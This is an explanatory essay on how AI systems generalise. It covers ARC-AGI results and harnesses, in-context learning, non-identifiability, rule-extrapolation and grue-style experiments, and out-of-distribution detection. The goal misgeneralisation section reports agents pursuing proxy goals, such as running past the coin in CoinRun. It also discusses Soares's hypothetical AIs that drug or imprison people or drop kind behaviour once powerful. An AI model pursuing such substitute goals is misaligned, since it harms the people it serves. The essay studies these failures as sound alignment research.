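The puzzles have become much cheaper for AI models to solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an early reasoning model cost $27 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in its cheaper mode, compared with about $5 for a person. By mid-2026, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92% of ARC-AGI-1 at $1.04 per puzzle and 72% of ARC-AGI-2 at $2.74 per puzzle.

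Contest entries must run offline on modest hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that their best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025, at $0.20 per puzzle, to 91.25% in December 2026. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

Playing the games is still expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human testers earned about $18 per game completed, so the model cost about 19 times as much. ARC Prize adds that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost 0.067 cents per game. By that measure the model is about half a million times as expensive, but this compares the retail price of running the model with the cost of a person's energy alone.

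The same model scored only 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098, when ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. With that harness, the model kept only the notes it chose to write down. The 99.9% run used an adapter that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI had argued in July that such differences affect scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at two-dimensional games even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture in mathematics.

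*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) seems to give the software too much credit. Some harnesses do contain human strategy. The ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested these on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's adapter, however, preserves only the model's earlier reasoning, as ARC Prize describes it, and people also do worse if they forget their reasoning after every move.

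With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a generally sceptical commentary, the psychologist Gary Marcus calls the model impressive and asks how robust the ability is. The result also raises a difficulty on Chollet's own terms, because the private games were new to OpenAI but their format was not. OpenAI had published a post about the format five weeks before ARC Prize announced the result.

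### Whether people generalise better

In November 2025, about nine months before Astra's results, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but even more extreme, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that companies choose training tasks with the published benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models score well on benchmarks but fail in puzzling ways at work.

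Andrew Ng similarly argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that a typical person has read far less text than a leading model and practised far less with computers, yet can generalise to a far wider range of tasks. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may have to build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng suggests that people may generalise better because they get continuous feedback, have better ways of representing what they see, and use other mechanisms that nobody yet understands.

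In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Shashwat Goel (shash42) argues that generalisation is a matter of degree, not something a system either has or lacks. In his view, it depends on how far a case is from what the system has seen and how much optimisation nearby environments received. People cope very well with changes in their physical surroundings, which evolution had a long time to prepare them for, but most find new mathematics hard. Models likewise do well near the tasks developers trained them on. Goel also counts thinking during a task as optimisation, if the system can check its own work.

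Sutskever had anticipated part of this argument. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but evolution may have supplied the eyesight and coordination. Sutskever recalls that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn them reliably from little practice, Sutskever argues, they probably have a better method of learning, not just a better starting point.

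Goel and Sutskever draw opposite lessons from mathematics, but they could both be right, because Goel is thinking of how hard people find it and Sutskever of how little material they need to learn it. Sutskever's argument assumes, however, that older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, contribute little to mathematics, which is far from obvious.

Goel's account has its own weakness. Unless someone can say in advance which environments are "nearby", any success can count as proof that the task was close to training, and any failure as proof that it was far from it.

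### What counts as experience

How Astra's learning speed compares with people's depends on when the counting starts. If it starts with the first move of a game, Astra learned faster than the median human tester on nearly every level.

If experience is counted from birth, people learn from far less text than language models do. Suppose that a child hears or reads 30,000 words a day. By the age of fifteen that is about 164 million words, while K2-Horizon's pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens, around 90,000 times as many. But children also learn from sight. If each waking second of it counted as 1,000 tokens, the same child would have taken in about 315 billion, and the ratio would fall below 50. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, as any other figure would be. Chollet's measure would exclude most of this input as irrelevant or repetitive, though nobody knows how much of it helps with a given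 task.

If we count evolution, it matters whether we count the process or the result. The process was billions of years of trial and error, but the resulting human genome can hold less than a gigabyte. Chollet counts only what the newborn learner contains, and argues that evolution passes on information very slowly and can only encode what stays stable for long periods. Sutskever grants that pre-training plays something like the role of both childhood and evolution, but thinks that fifteen-year-olds, who have much less knowledge than a model, understand what they know more deeply.

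Whether pre-training counts as priors or as experience can make a large difference in Chollet's formula. Both lower a system's score, but priors can never exceed 1, however inefficiently the system acquired them, while experience has no upper limit. The slow learner in the example above had an experience of 3.0. If its developers froze it afterwards and presented it as a new system facing a related task, all that practice would count as priors of at most 1. Treating pre-training as "evolution", and therefore as priors, makes a model that needed a lot of it look more efficient than it was.

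Some researchers avoid the problem by limiting both. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on only about 1,000 puzzles, including the demonstration pairs from the test puzzles. Vakde regards ARC as still unsolved for systems with so little data. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, went further and used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules using hand-written detectors for things like objects and symmetry, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. It has almost no experience, but the detectors count as priors on a developer-aware accounting. These scores are far below GPT-6.2's, but they are better evidence of what a learner can do with limited information.

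### Learning from a prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Astra and the contest systems relied on it heavily. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one contest system that tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs to files. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without changing any parameters in response to the test games.

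One could say that the model is only doing what training rewarded. If a web page lists English words with their French translations, a model that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the later lines better and get a lower loss. Next-token training therefore favours picking up patterns within a text, although a low loss does not guarantee this ability. Lake and Baroni also trained their network on exactly the skill they tested, which was combining words whose meanings kept changing.

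Chollet's formal account does not disqualify the model for this. In that account, a learner has a state that feedback can change, and the state could be a file of notes or a set of parameters. The definition of a single task matters more. If each game is a task, the model and its notes together learn a new one every time. If "working out unfamiliar grid games" is a single task, the trained model is already the finished program for it, and by Chollet's measure a finished program has skill, not intelligence.

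The notes are some evidence of real learning, because they record facts about a game that the model could not have known beforehand. In one game, Astra tracked the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in its own shorthand. But a model could produce such notes either by building an unfamiliar rule from parts or by recognising a rule it had practised elsewhere. Picking one out of 1,000 known rules takes only about ten bits of information, so a model with a large enough stock of rules could look like a very fast learner. ARC Prize can keep its games private and make them unlike one another, but it can't check how many similar games a company has generated for training.

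## Generalisation as the behaviour that training leaves undetermined

Some researchers think the interesting question about generalisation is how a model behaves where the training objective doesn't determine its behaviour. If many possible models reach the same best training score, something other than that score must determine how each behaves outside training.

Reizinger and colleagues make this case for language models by contrasting two regimes. In the interpolation regime, a model fits its training sample as well as possible, but many models can do so and still differ in their loss on new samples. The image classifiers that memorised random labels were in this regime. In the saturation regime, a model also has the lowest possible loss on new samples. Many models can share that loss and still differ in how they respond to prompts unlike their training text, whether they can learn from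 examples in a prompt, and how they change under further training.

No real language model has reached the lowest possible loss, so the saturation regime is an idealisation. It is still informative, because if a perfect score does not determine a property, a nearly perfect score does not either.

### Prompts with zero probability

Statisticians measure how far a model's distribution $q$ is from the true distribution $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

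$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The average next-token loss over whole texts equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on $p$, so lowering one lowers the other. Because a language model assigns probabilities one token at a time, the divergence is also a sum over all the possible openings $c$ of a text:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p(c)\;\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

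Here $p(c)$ is the probability that a text begins with $c$, and the divergence on the right compares the true and predicted probabilities of the next token. If no text begins with $c$, then $p(c)$ is zero, so the model's continuations of $c$ add nothing to the sum, and there is no true continuation to compare them with.

Suppose a language has only two strings, "ab" and "aabb", which are equally common. The first letter is always a, the second is a or b with equal probability, and everything after that is certain. The lowest possible loss is therefore 0.69 nats per string, all from the second letter. A model reaches this loss if it gives the right probabilities after every opening that occurs, such as "a", "ab" and "aa". No string in the language begins with "abaa", so models with this loss can continue that prompt differently. One might write "bb", another might write "aaaa", and a third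 might stop.

Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not determine it. How a model continues "abaa" is non-identifiable in this sense.

### Breaking one rule and keeping another

Reizinger and colleagues used a language that they describe by two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an a never follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, and no continuation can fix that. A model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's, which Reizinger and colleagues call "rule extrapolation".

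A model could produce the language perfectly by either of two methods, which is why it might or might not do this. One method keeps a tally of a's minus b's and, once it has started on the b's, writes them until the tally is zero. After "abaa" the tally is 2, so it adds two b's and the numbers match. The other method counts the a's in the opening run and stops after the same number of b's. It finds one a and one b at the start of "abaa", so it stops at once, leaving three a's and one b.

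Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on the language and gave it eight-letter prompts that no continuation could make grammatical. Averaged over 20 random seeds, its completions had equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time. Untrained networks of the same design never did this. They also trained two other versions with an additional loss term, using helpful examples for one and poisoned examples for the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of rule extrapolation differed greatly.

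The test loss therefore cannot explain the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, but this is mostly a name for whatever the loss does not explain. An untrained network is also a weak baseline, because a model that had learned only to finish with a short run of b's would sometimes make the numbers equal by accident.

A follow-up paper, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), includes the prompt "bbaab", which seems harder than "abaa". Adding one a would make the numbers of a's and b's equal, but that a would come straight after a b, which never happened in training. The model can therefore follow one rule only by breaking the other again. After "abaa", it only needs to write b's, as it always did at the end of a string.

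### Prompts that are merely rare

It is hard to be sure that any prompt has exactly zero probability in web text. Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to prompts that are possible but very rare, using in-context learning as their example. Xie and colleagues had already shown that a model that perfectly matches text from a certain kind of random generator will also learn tasks from examples in its prompt, given enough of them.

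Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can match its training distribution almost perfectly and still fail to learn from examples in its prompt. Suppose we change a model that does learn from examples, but only on long prompts that list them, by swapping the probabilities of its best and second-best answers. It now gives the wrong answer on those prompts. If one document in a billion contains such a prompt, and the two answers had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the swap adds $0.8 \ln 9$, or about 1.76, to the loss on each of those documents, but less than 0.000000002 to the average loss over all documents. Any particular prompt becomes less probable as it gets longer, so however small a difference in average loss we allow, a model can stay within it and still fail on some sufficiently long prompts.

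This proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would ever produce one. Language models do learn from their prompts, and it would be strange for gradient descent to find a swap that applies only to lists of examples. Reizinger and colleagues accept this, but argue that a low loss does not by itself imply the ability to learn from prompts, so an explanation of that ability has to include something besides low loss.

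Even two models that give identical outputs for every possible input can behave differently after further training, because the same function can correspond to different parameter values, which training may change in different directions. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its outputs. Training the larger network led to a different solution from the embedded one, with the same pre-training loss. After fine-tuning, the two solutions' accuracy on a later task differed by 10%.

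Reizinger and colleagues see some advantage in an objective that many solutions satisfy equally well. The next-token objective doesn't fully describe what people want from a language model, so if it had a single best solution, that solution might not be very useful. When there are many, a suitable inductive bias can lead training to a useful one.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem in the middle of the twentieth century. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future date $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses disagree about the colour of every emerald first examined after $t$.

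Goodman's riddle remains even if we set aside Hume's doubts and assume that the future will resemble the past, because future emeralds could resemble past ones by being green or by being grue. The date $t$ plays the same role as the number 1 in the example of the two rules that agree between 0 and 1.

An obvious reply is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. But imagine people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word with a date in it. (Measures of simplicity that use description length have the same trouble.)

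Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this answer is inadequate. Other philosophers reply that the two words are equally suitable for prediction only in a very contrived world. In the real one, the colour of emeralds is connected to chemistry and the physics of light, so a defender of "grue" would have to rewrite those sciences too. This seems a good reason for people to expect green emeralds, but it relies on much other knowledge. A small network trained on only one kind of data has no such knowledge, so its predictions about new cases have to come from its design and the way it learns.

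### Networks whose data fit two rules

Researchers can train hundreds of neural networks on data that fit two rules and count how many follow each rule, whereas Goodman could only argue about which prediction a learner ought to make.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The transformers differed in depth, width, random seed and weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small during training. Every valid string in training, such as "()(())", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was also properly nested. Invalid strings had neither property. A transformer could therefore label every training string correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the transformers on strings like "))((()", which have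 equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

All 270 networks correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind. On unfamiliar kinds, most followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, but a third group classified a string as valid if its first bracket was an opening one. They cannot have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, since it would mislabel half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of strings they were trained on.

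One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the random seed. An earlier version of the study, *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, found that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule from such data.

Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, and the nesting rule more common in networks with two. Because weight decay is supposed to favour simple solutions, Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the network. This resembles the point about "grue" and "bleen", where simplicity depends on the vocabulary instead of the architecture.

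Another experiment used two mathematical groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third, so a kind of multiplication table can describe it completely. The first group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Each element of the second group pairs one of the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps with a switch that is on or off, which also gives 120 elements. The researchers matched the elements of the two groups so that their tables agreed on 7,920 of 14,400 entries.

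The researchers trained 100 networks on exactly those shared entries, changing only the random starting values of the parameters. About 4% of the networks learned the full table of rearrangements, about 6% learned the one with the switch, and the rest learned neither. With a similar pair of 24-element groups and 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned the rearrangements, 0.5% learned the alternative, and 93% learned neither. They found some signs that networks tend to learn simpler solutions, but found no measure of a group's complexity that always predicted which group a network would learn.

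The networks that learned neither table may have done more than memorise their data. The researchers suspect that some had found a simple pattern that matches neither group. When the researchers trained networks on only 60% of the shared entries, the networks always got the rest right too, so they generalised perfectly by the standard of statistical learning theory.

A network can also lose a rule it has learned. The researchers trained some networks on a random sample of the complete rearrangement table until they got the whole table right, then continued training on the shared entries alone. In about 7% of cases, the network partly lost the rearrangement table while remaining perfect on the shared entries. The new data was consistent with what these networks had learned, but the loss no longer covered the other entries, so the parameters could change in ways that spoiled those answers without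 increasing the loss.

### Back and forth during pre-training

These networks are tiny, and their builders created the ambiguity deliberately. In May 2026, Wen, Wu and colleagues reported something similar in full-sized language models in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They tested checkpoints, which are copies saved during pre-training, from four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A model that follows a superficial pattern would answer their questions differently from one that does the task.

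In one test, the prompt contains several solved sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by the question "68 - 60". Continuing the sequence gives 4, while subtracting gives 8. The model OLMo3 32B got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call these sudden changes "mode-hopping". They also found them in tests that swapped the labels of positive and negative reviews or set common misconceptions against surprising truths.

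They checked several mundane explanations for the jumps. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly over the same checkpoints, so the jumps were not general noise. The probabilities of the answers jumped along with the accuracy. One more training step hardly changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them.

Wen and colleagues think that circuits for the superficial pattern and for the real task compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which circuits dominate. As a preliminary check, they continued training one checkpoint on data selected for their effect on this behaviour. They could stabilise the model in either mode, while with randomly chosen data it kept switching between the two. Larger models did the real task more often, but still switched on harder questions.

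The next-token objective has little to do with which answer is correct here. Prompts like these are presumably rare in the training text, so a model's answers to them hardly affect its average loss. A web page on which the last three answers were 1, 2 and 3 might even be quite likely to continue with 4. Wen and colleagues call a model that follows the pattern a "parrot" and one that does the sum "intelligence", but their standard doesn't come from the objective.

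These labels also wrongly suggest that the whole model switches at once. In the paper's own data, the correlation across checkpoints between results on two standard collections of film reviews was only 0.43, and between tests of sentiment and tests of topic it was below 0.1. The same checkpoint could therefore follow a superficial pattern on one dataset and work out the task on another.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* tracked features inside models across checkpoints and found smoother change. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones formed later. The two findings are compatible if a model keeps the features for both answers and jumps between the answers when the features for one gain more influence than the features for the other.

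Wen and colleagues also tested whether simpler solutions generalise better, using several measures of simplicity. The average correlations with generalisation were between 0.45 and 0.54, but they had picked the best layer of the network for each measure, and a random measure reached 0.4 in the same way. Some checkpoints that generalised well looked simple, and others looked complex.

The choice of checkpoint also affected later training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two checkpoints on mathematics, one taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of pre-training and the other after 4.9 trillion. The earlier checkpoint, which had done better on their small tests, improved much more on science questions and even did better than the final pre-training checkpoint.

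### From rules to goals

In reinforcement learning, two different goals can both fit the training data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward.

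When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. It reached the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would have by chance, so the coin may have had some influence. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found a similar small advantage and suggests that it could simply come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

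This behaviour fits the goal "go to the right", but it also fits the goal of reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, continuing to the right.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. The training levels already had different layouts and obstacles, but this variety had taught the agent only how to get around. To learn about the coin, it needed levels in which the coin and the right-hand end were in different places. The agent in *CoinRun* learned to go for the coin in another way, by continuing to learn in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about reward there.

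Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from a loss of skill, in which an agent gets stuck or acts at random. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent pursues some reward $R$, and the other is that it follows some arbitrary policy $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

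where $\eta$ gives the prior weight of each reward or policy. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the old location of its goal counted as goal-directed with a probability of 99.99%. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 7%. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

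Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems without reinforcement learning. In the new setting, the model must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. The model need not contain any representation of a goal. In one of their examples, the prompt for the language model Gopher contained ten dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values. When a later expression had no unknowns, as in $6 + 2$, Gopher asked "What's 6?" The ten dialogues fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first".

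Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals when these are easier to learn than the intended one, for example because they offer more frequent feedback. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed this, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them.

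### Whether anything went wrong

In one of the maze games, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had never separated colour from shape, so the reward does not determine which choice is correct. Langosco and colleagues say this is goal misgeneralisation if the agent is meant to collect lines.

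In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares (2023) says he thinks the term is misleading. He describes two imaginary AIs that both make people happy during training by telling jokes and buying flowers. One cares about a concept close to happiness, and when it becomes powerful it locks people in cells and drugs them with opiates. The other never cared about happiness. It has a mixture of desires, such as desires for energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behaviour during training but no longer do so afterwards.

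Soares thinks "misgeneralisation" describes both cases poorly, especially the second. He compares it to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced a species that invented condoms. Humans had never been pursuing a concept of genetic fitness, so they did not extend that concept wrongly. He worries that people who conflate the two cases will expect the problem to disappear as AIs understand human concepts better. An AI could understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else.

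Steven Byrnes replied that "generalisation" need not refer to anything happening in the AI's mind. The AI receives rewards in some situations and then acts in others, and how it generalised is just whatever determines those later actions. The "mis" in "misgeneralisation" expresses the programmer's point of view. A programmer whose code does Y instead of X says that it did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't follow the plan for the software. Another commenter accepted this but still thought that "misgeneralisation" suggests a natural, correct way to generalise. They proposed "malgeneralisation" instead, but conceded that people might take this to mean malicious generalisation.

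Byrnes's reply works well for CoinRun, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and their reward rule can grade the new levels unchanged. The reply works for the yellow gem only once someone says whether the lines or the colour mattered. Similarly, the language has no correct continuation for the prompt "abaa", so counting equal numbers of a's and b's as success was the researchers' choice, and someone else might have wanted the model to stop.

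A researcher who worked on the CoinRun paper raised a different objection in the same discussion. If developers reward an AI for making people happy, and it does so by giving them opiates, it may still be doing well by the training objective. In that case the developers specified the wrong objective, and the AI did not misgeneralise. The researcher admitted that it is questionable to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution at all, but knew of no definition without similarly serious flaws.

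None of these replies quite answers Soares's complaint that one word covers failures with different causes and different remedies. We can judge a system's behaviour wrong by comparing it with the intended behaviour, but this doesn't show whether the system has a single mistaken goal or no single goal. CoinRun gives some reason to distinguish these cases. The agent has one component that chooses its moves and another, the critic, that estimates how much reward lies ahead. In the levels with the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent ran on through it.

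## Whether anyone can say what lies outside a large model's training

Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin was at the right-hand end of every CoinRun training level, so they could be certain that a coin anywhere else was new to the agent. Few people can be similarly certain about what is new to a large language model. K2-Horizon's pre-training alone used 15.1 trillion tokens, and many developers do not publish their data. One could conclude that "inside" and "outside" no longer have a usable meaning for such models.

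Part of the difficulty is logical, because a set has an outside only relative to some larger set. For someone who knows hundreds of board games, a new one is outside the set of games they have played but inside the set of games with dice, pieces and turns. If a language model learns the same game, whether it has gone "beyond its training" depends on which set the speaker has in mind. The phrase can cover anything from answering a slightly reworded question to developing a new science.

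### The convex hull

Geometry seems to offer a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. A small photograph with 3,072 colour values is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard definition, in which a model interpolates if a new point is inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates otherwise. This works well for the two rules that agree between 0 and 1, since the hull is that interval.

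In high dimensions, however, nearly every new point falls outside the hull. Suppose there are 999 training points, and every coordinate of every point is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A new point can be inside the hull only if, in every coordinate, it lies between the smallest and largest training values. In any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it falls outside that range with probability 0.002. The chance that it falls within the range in all $d$ coordinates is $0.998^d$, which is 99.8% for one coordinate, 82% for 100 and 0.2% for 3,072. Even a point within every range may be outside the hull, because the ranges form a box and the hull doesn't fill its corners.

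Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a new point is almost certainly outside the hull unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. For 100 dimensions, that is $2^{50}/100$, or about 11 trillion.

Balestriero and colleagues found much the same for real photographs as for random points. They took random subsets of the 512 features that a trained network computes from each ImageNet photograph. The share of test photographs inside the hull of the training photographs was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

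They conclude that models in use today are almost always extrapolating, and that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. This does not show that every model goes beyond its training in an interesting sense, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training ones, and even ordinary new samples like these fall outside the hull. The hull also contains some images that look new. Averaging a training photograph of a cat with one of a truck, pixel by pixel, gives an image inside the hull, although the training data may contain nothing like it.

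A point's distance from the convex hull of the training set may be more informative than whether it is inside or outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10 is outside the hull, but not very far outside.

### Low density and missing samples

Another natural boundary, calling an input outside if its probability density under the training distribution is very low, can fail even if we know the density exactly. Zhang and Wischik (2022) show this in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, while data from another source have the same centre but a standard deviation of only 0.01. Under the training distribution, the average log density is $-1.42$ for its own samples and $-0.92$ for the foreign ones, which score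 higher because they all lie near the peak of the curve.

The same thing happens with real images. Zhang and Wischik cite a finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

A high density does not even imply that there are training examples nearby. Suppose each example is a point in 1,000 dimensions whose coordinates are drawn independently from the standard bell curve. The density is highest where all the coordinates are zero. But an example's squared distance from that peak is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is nearly always close to $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. No realistic sample would include a point near the peak.

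Zhang and Wischik recommend comparing the density under the training distribution, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the density under a specific alternative, $p_{\text{out}}$. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the probability that $x$ came from the alternative is

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)+p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Suppose that $x = 0$ and the training distribution is the standard normal distribution. If the alternative is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, the probability that $x$ came from outside the training distribution is 99%. If the alternative has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, the probability is 0.0004%. The input and the training distribution are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on which alternative someone chose.

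### Detectors that rely on the model

Many developers use a trained classifier to flag unfamiliar inputs. Some methods check whether an input's features (the values it produces inside the network) are far from those of the training data. Others check how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (ICML 2025) argues that neither check shows whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

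A classifier of cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs. If an aeroplane shares a feature that the classifier uses to recognise dogs, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced very similar features for cats and for dogs, though it had not been trained on dogs. A standard feature-based detector ranked a random dog as more unfamiliar than a random image from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

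Uncertainty is no more reliable as a sign of unfamiliar input, because familiar photographs that contain several objects also make a classifier unsure. When uncertainty-based detectors for 14 image classifiers were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar ones. Language models should have a similar problem, since they may be unsure of the next word simply because many words would fit.

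One fix is to add a category for "anything else", whose training examples must then represent everything else. In the paper's test, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines had a third category trained on cups and skyscrapers. The third category worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like the porcupines. Results improved only slowly with larger models and more data.

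Detectors can still be useful despite these results. A clinic that mainly worries about blurred photographs can train a detector on them. But the clinic has then chosen one meaning of "outside", and the detector may not work for another.

### Training on known data

Researchers can best answer the sceptics by creating a specific boundary and testing models on either side of it. They do not need a universal one. The most certain way to do this is to train a model from scratch on data whose contents they know, as in the letter-string experiments on the "mirage" of reasoning.

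In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens. They then put a typo in a chosen share of the words and observed what happened inside the model.

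Suresh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. When every word had a typo, the description needed nearly 30% more features than for clean text, and the number rose steadily with the share of words that had typos. They combined the strength of unusual features with the error in the description to score how unfamiliar a text is to the model. The average score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 for text with typos in half the words. But with typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped substantially with those of the training data. The score therefore measures how unusual the model's internal activity is, which is not quite the same as where the text came from.

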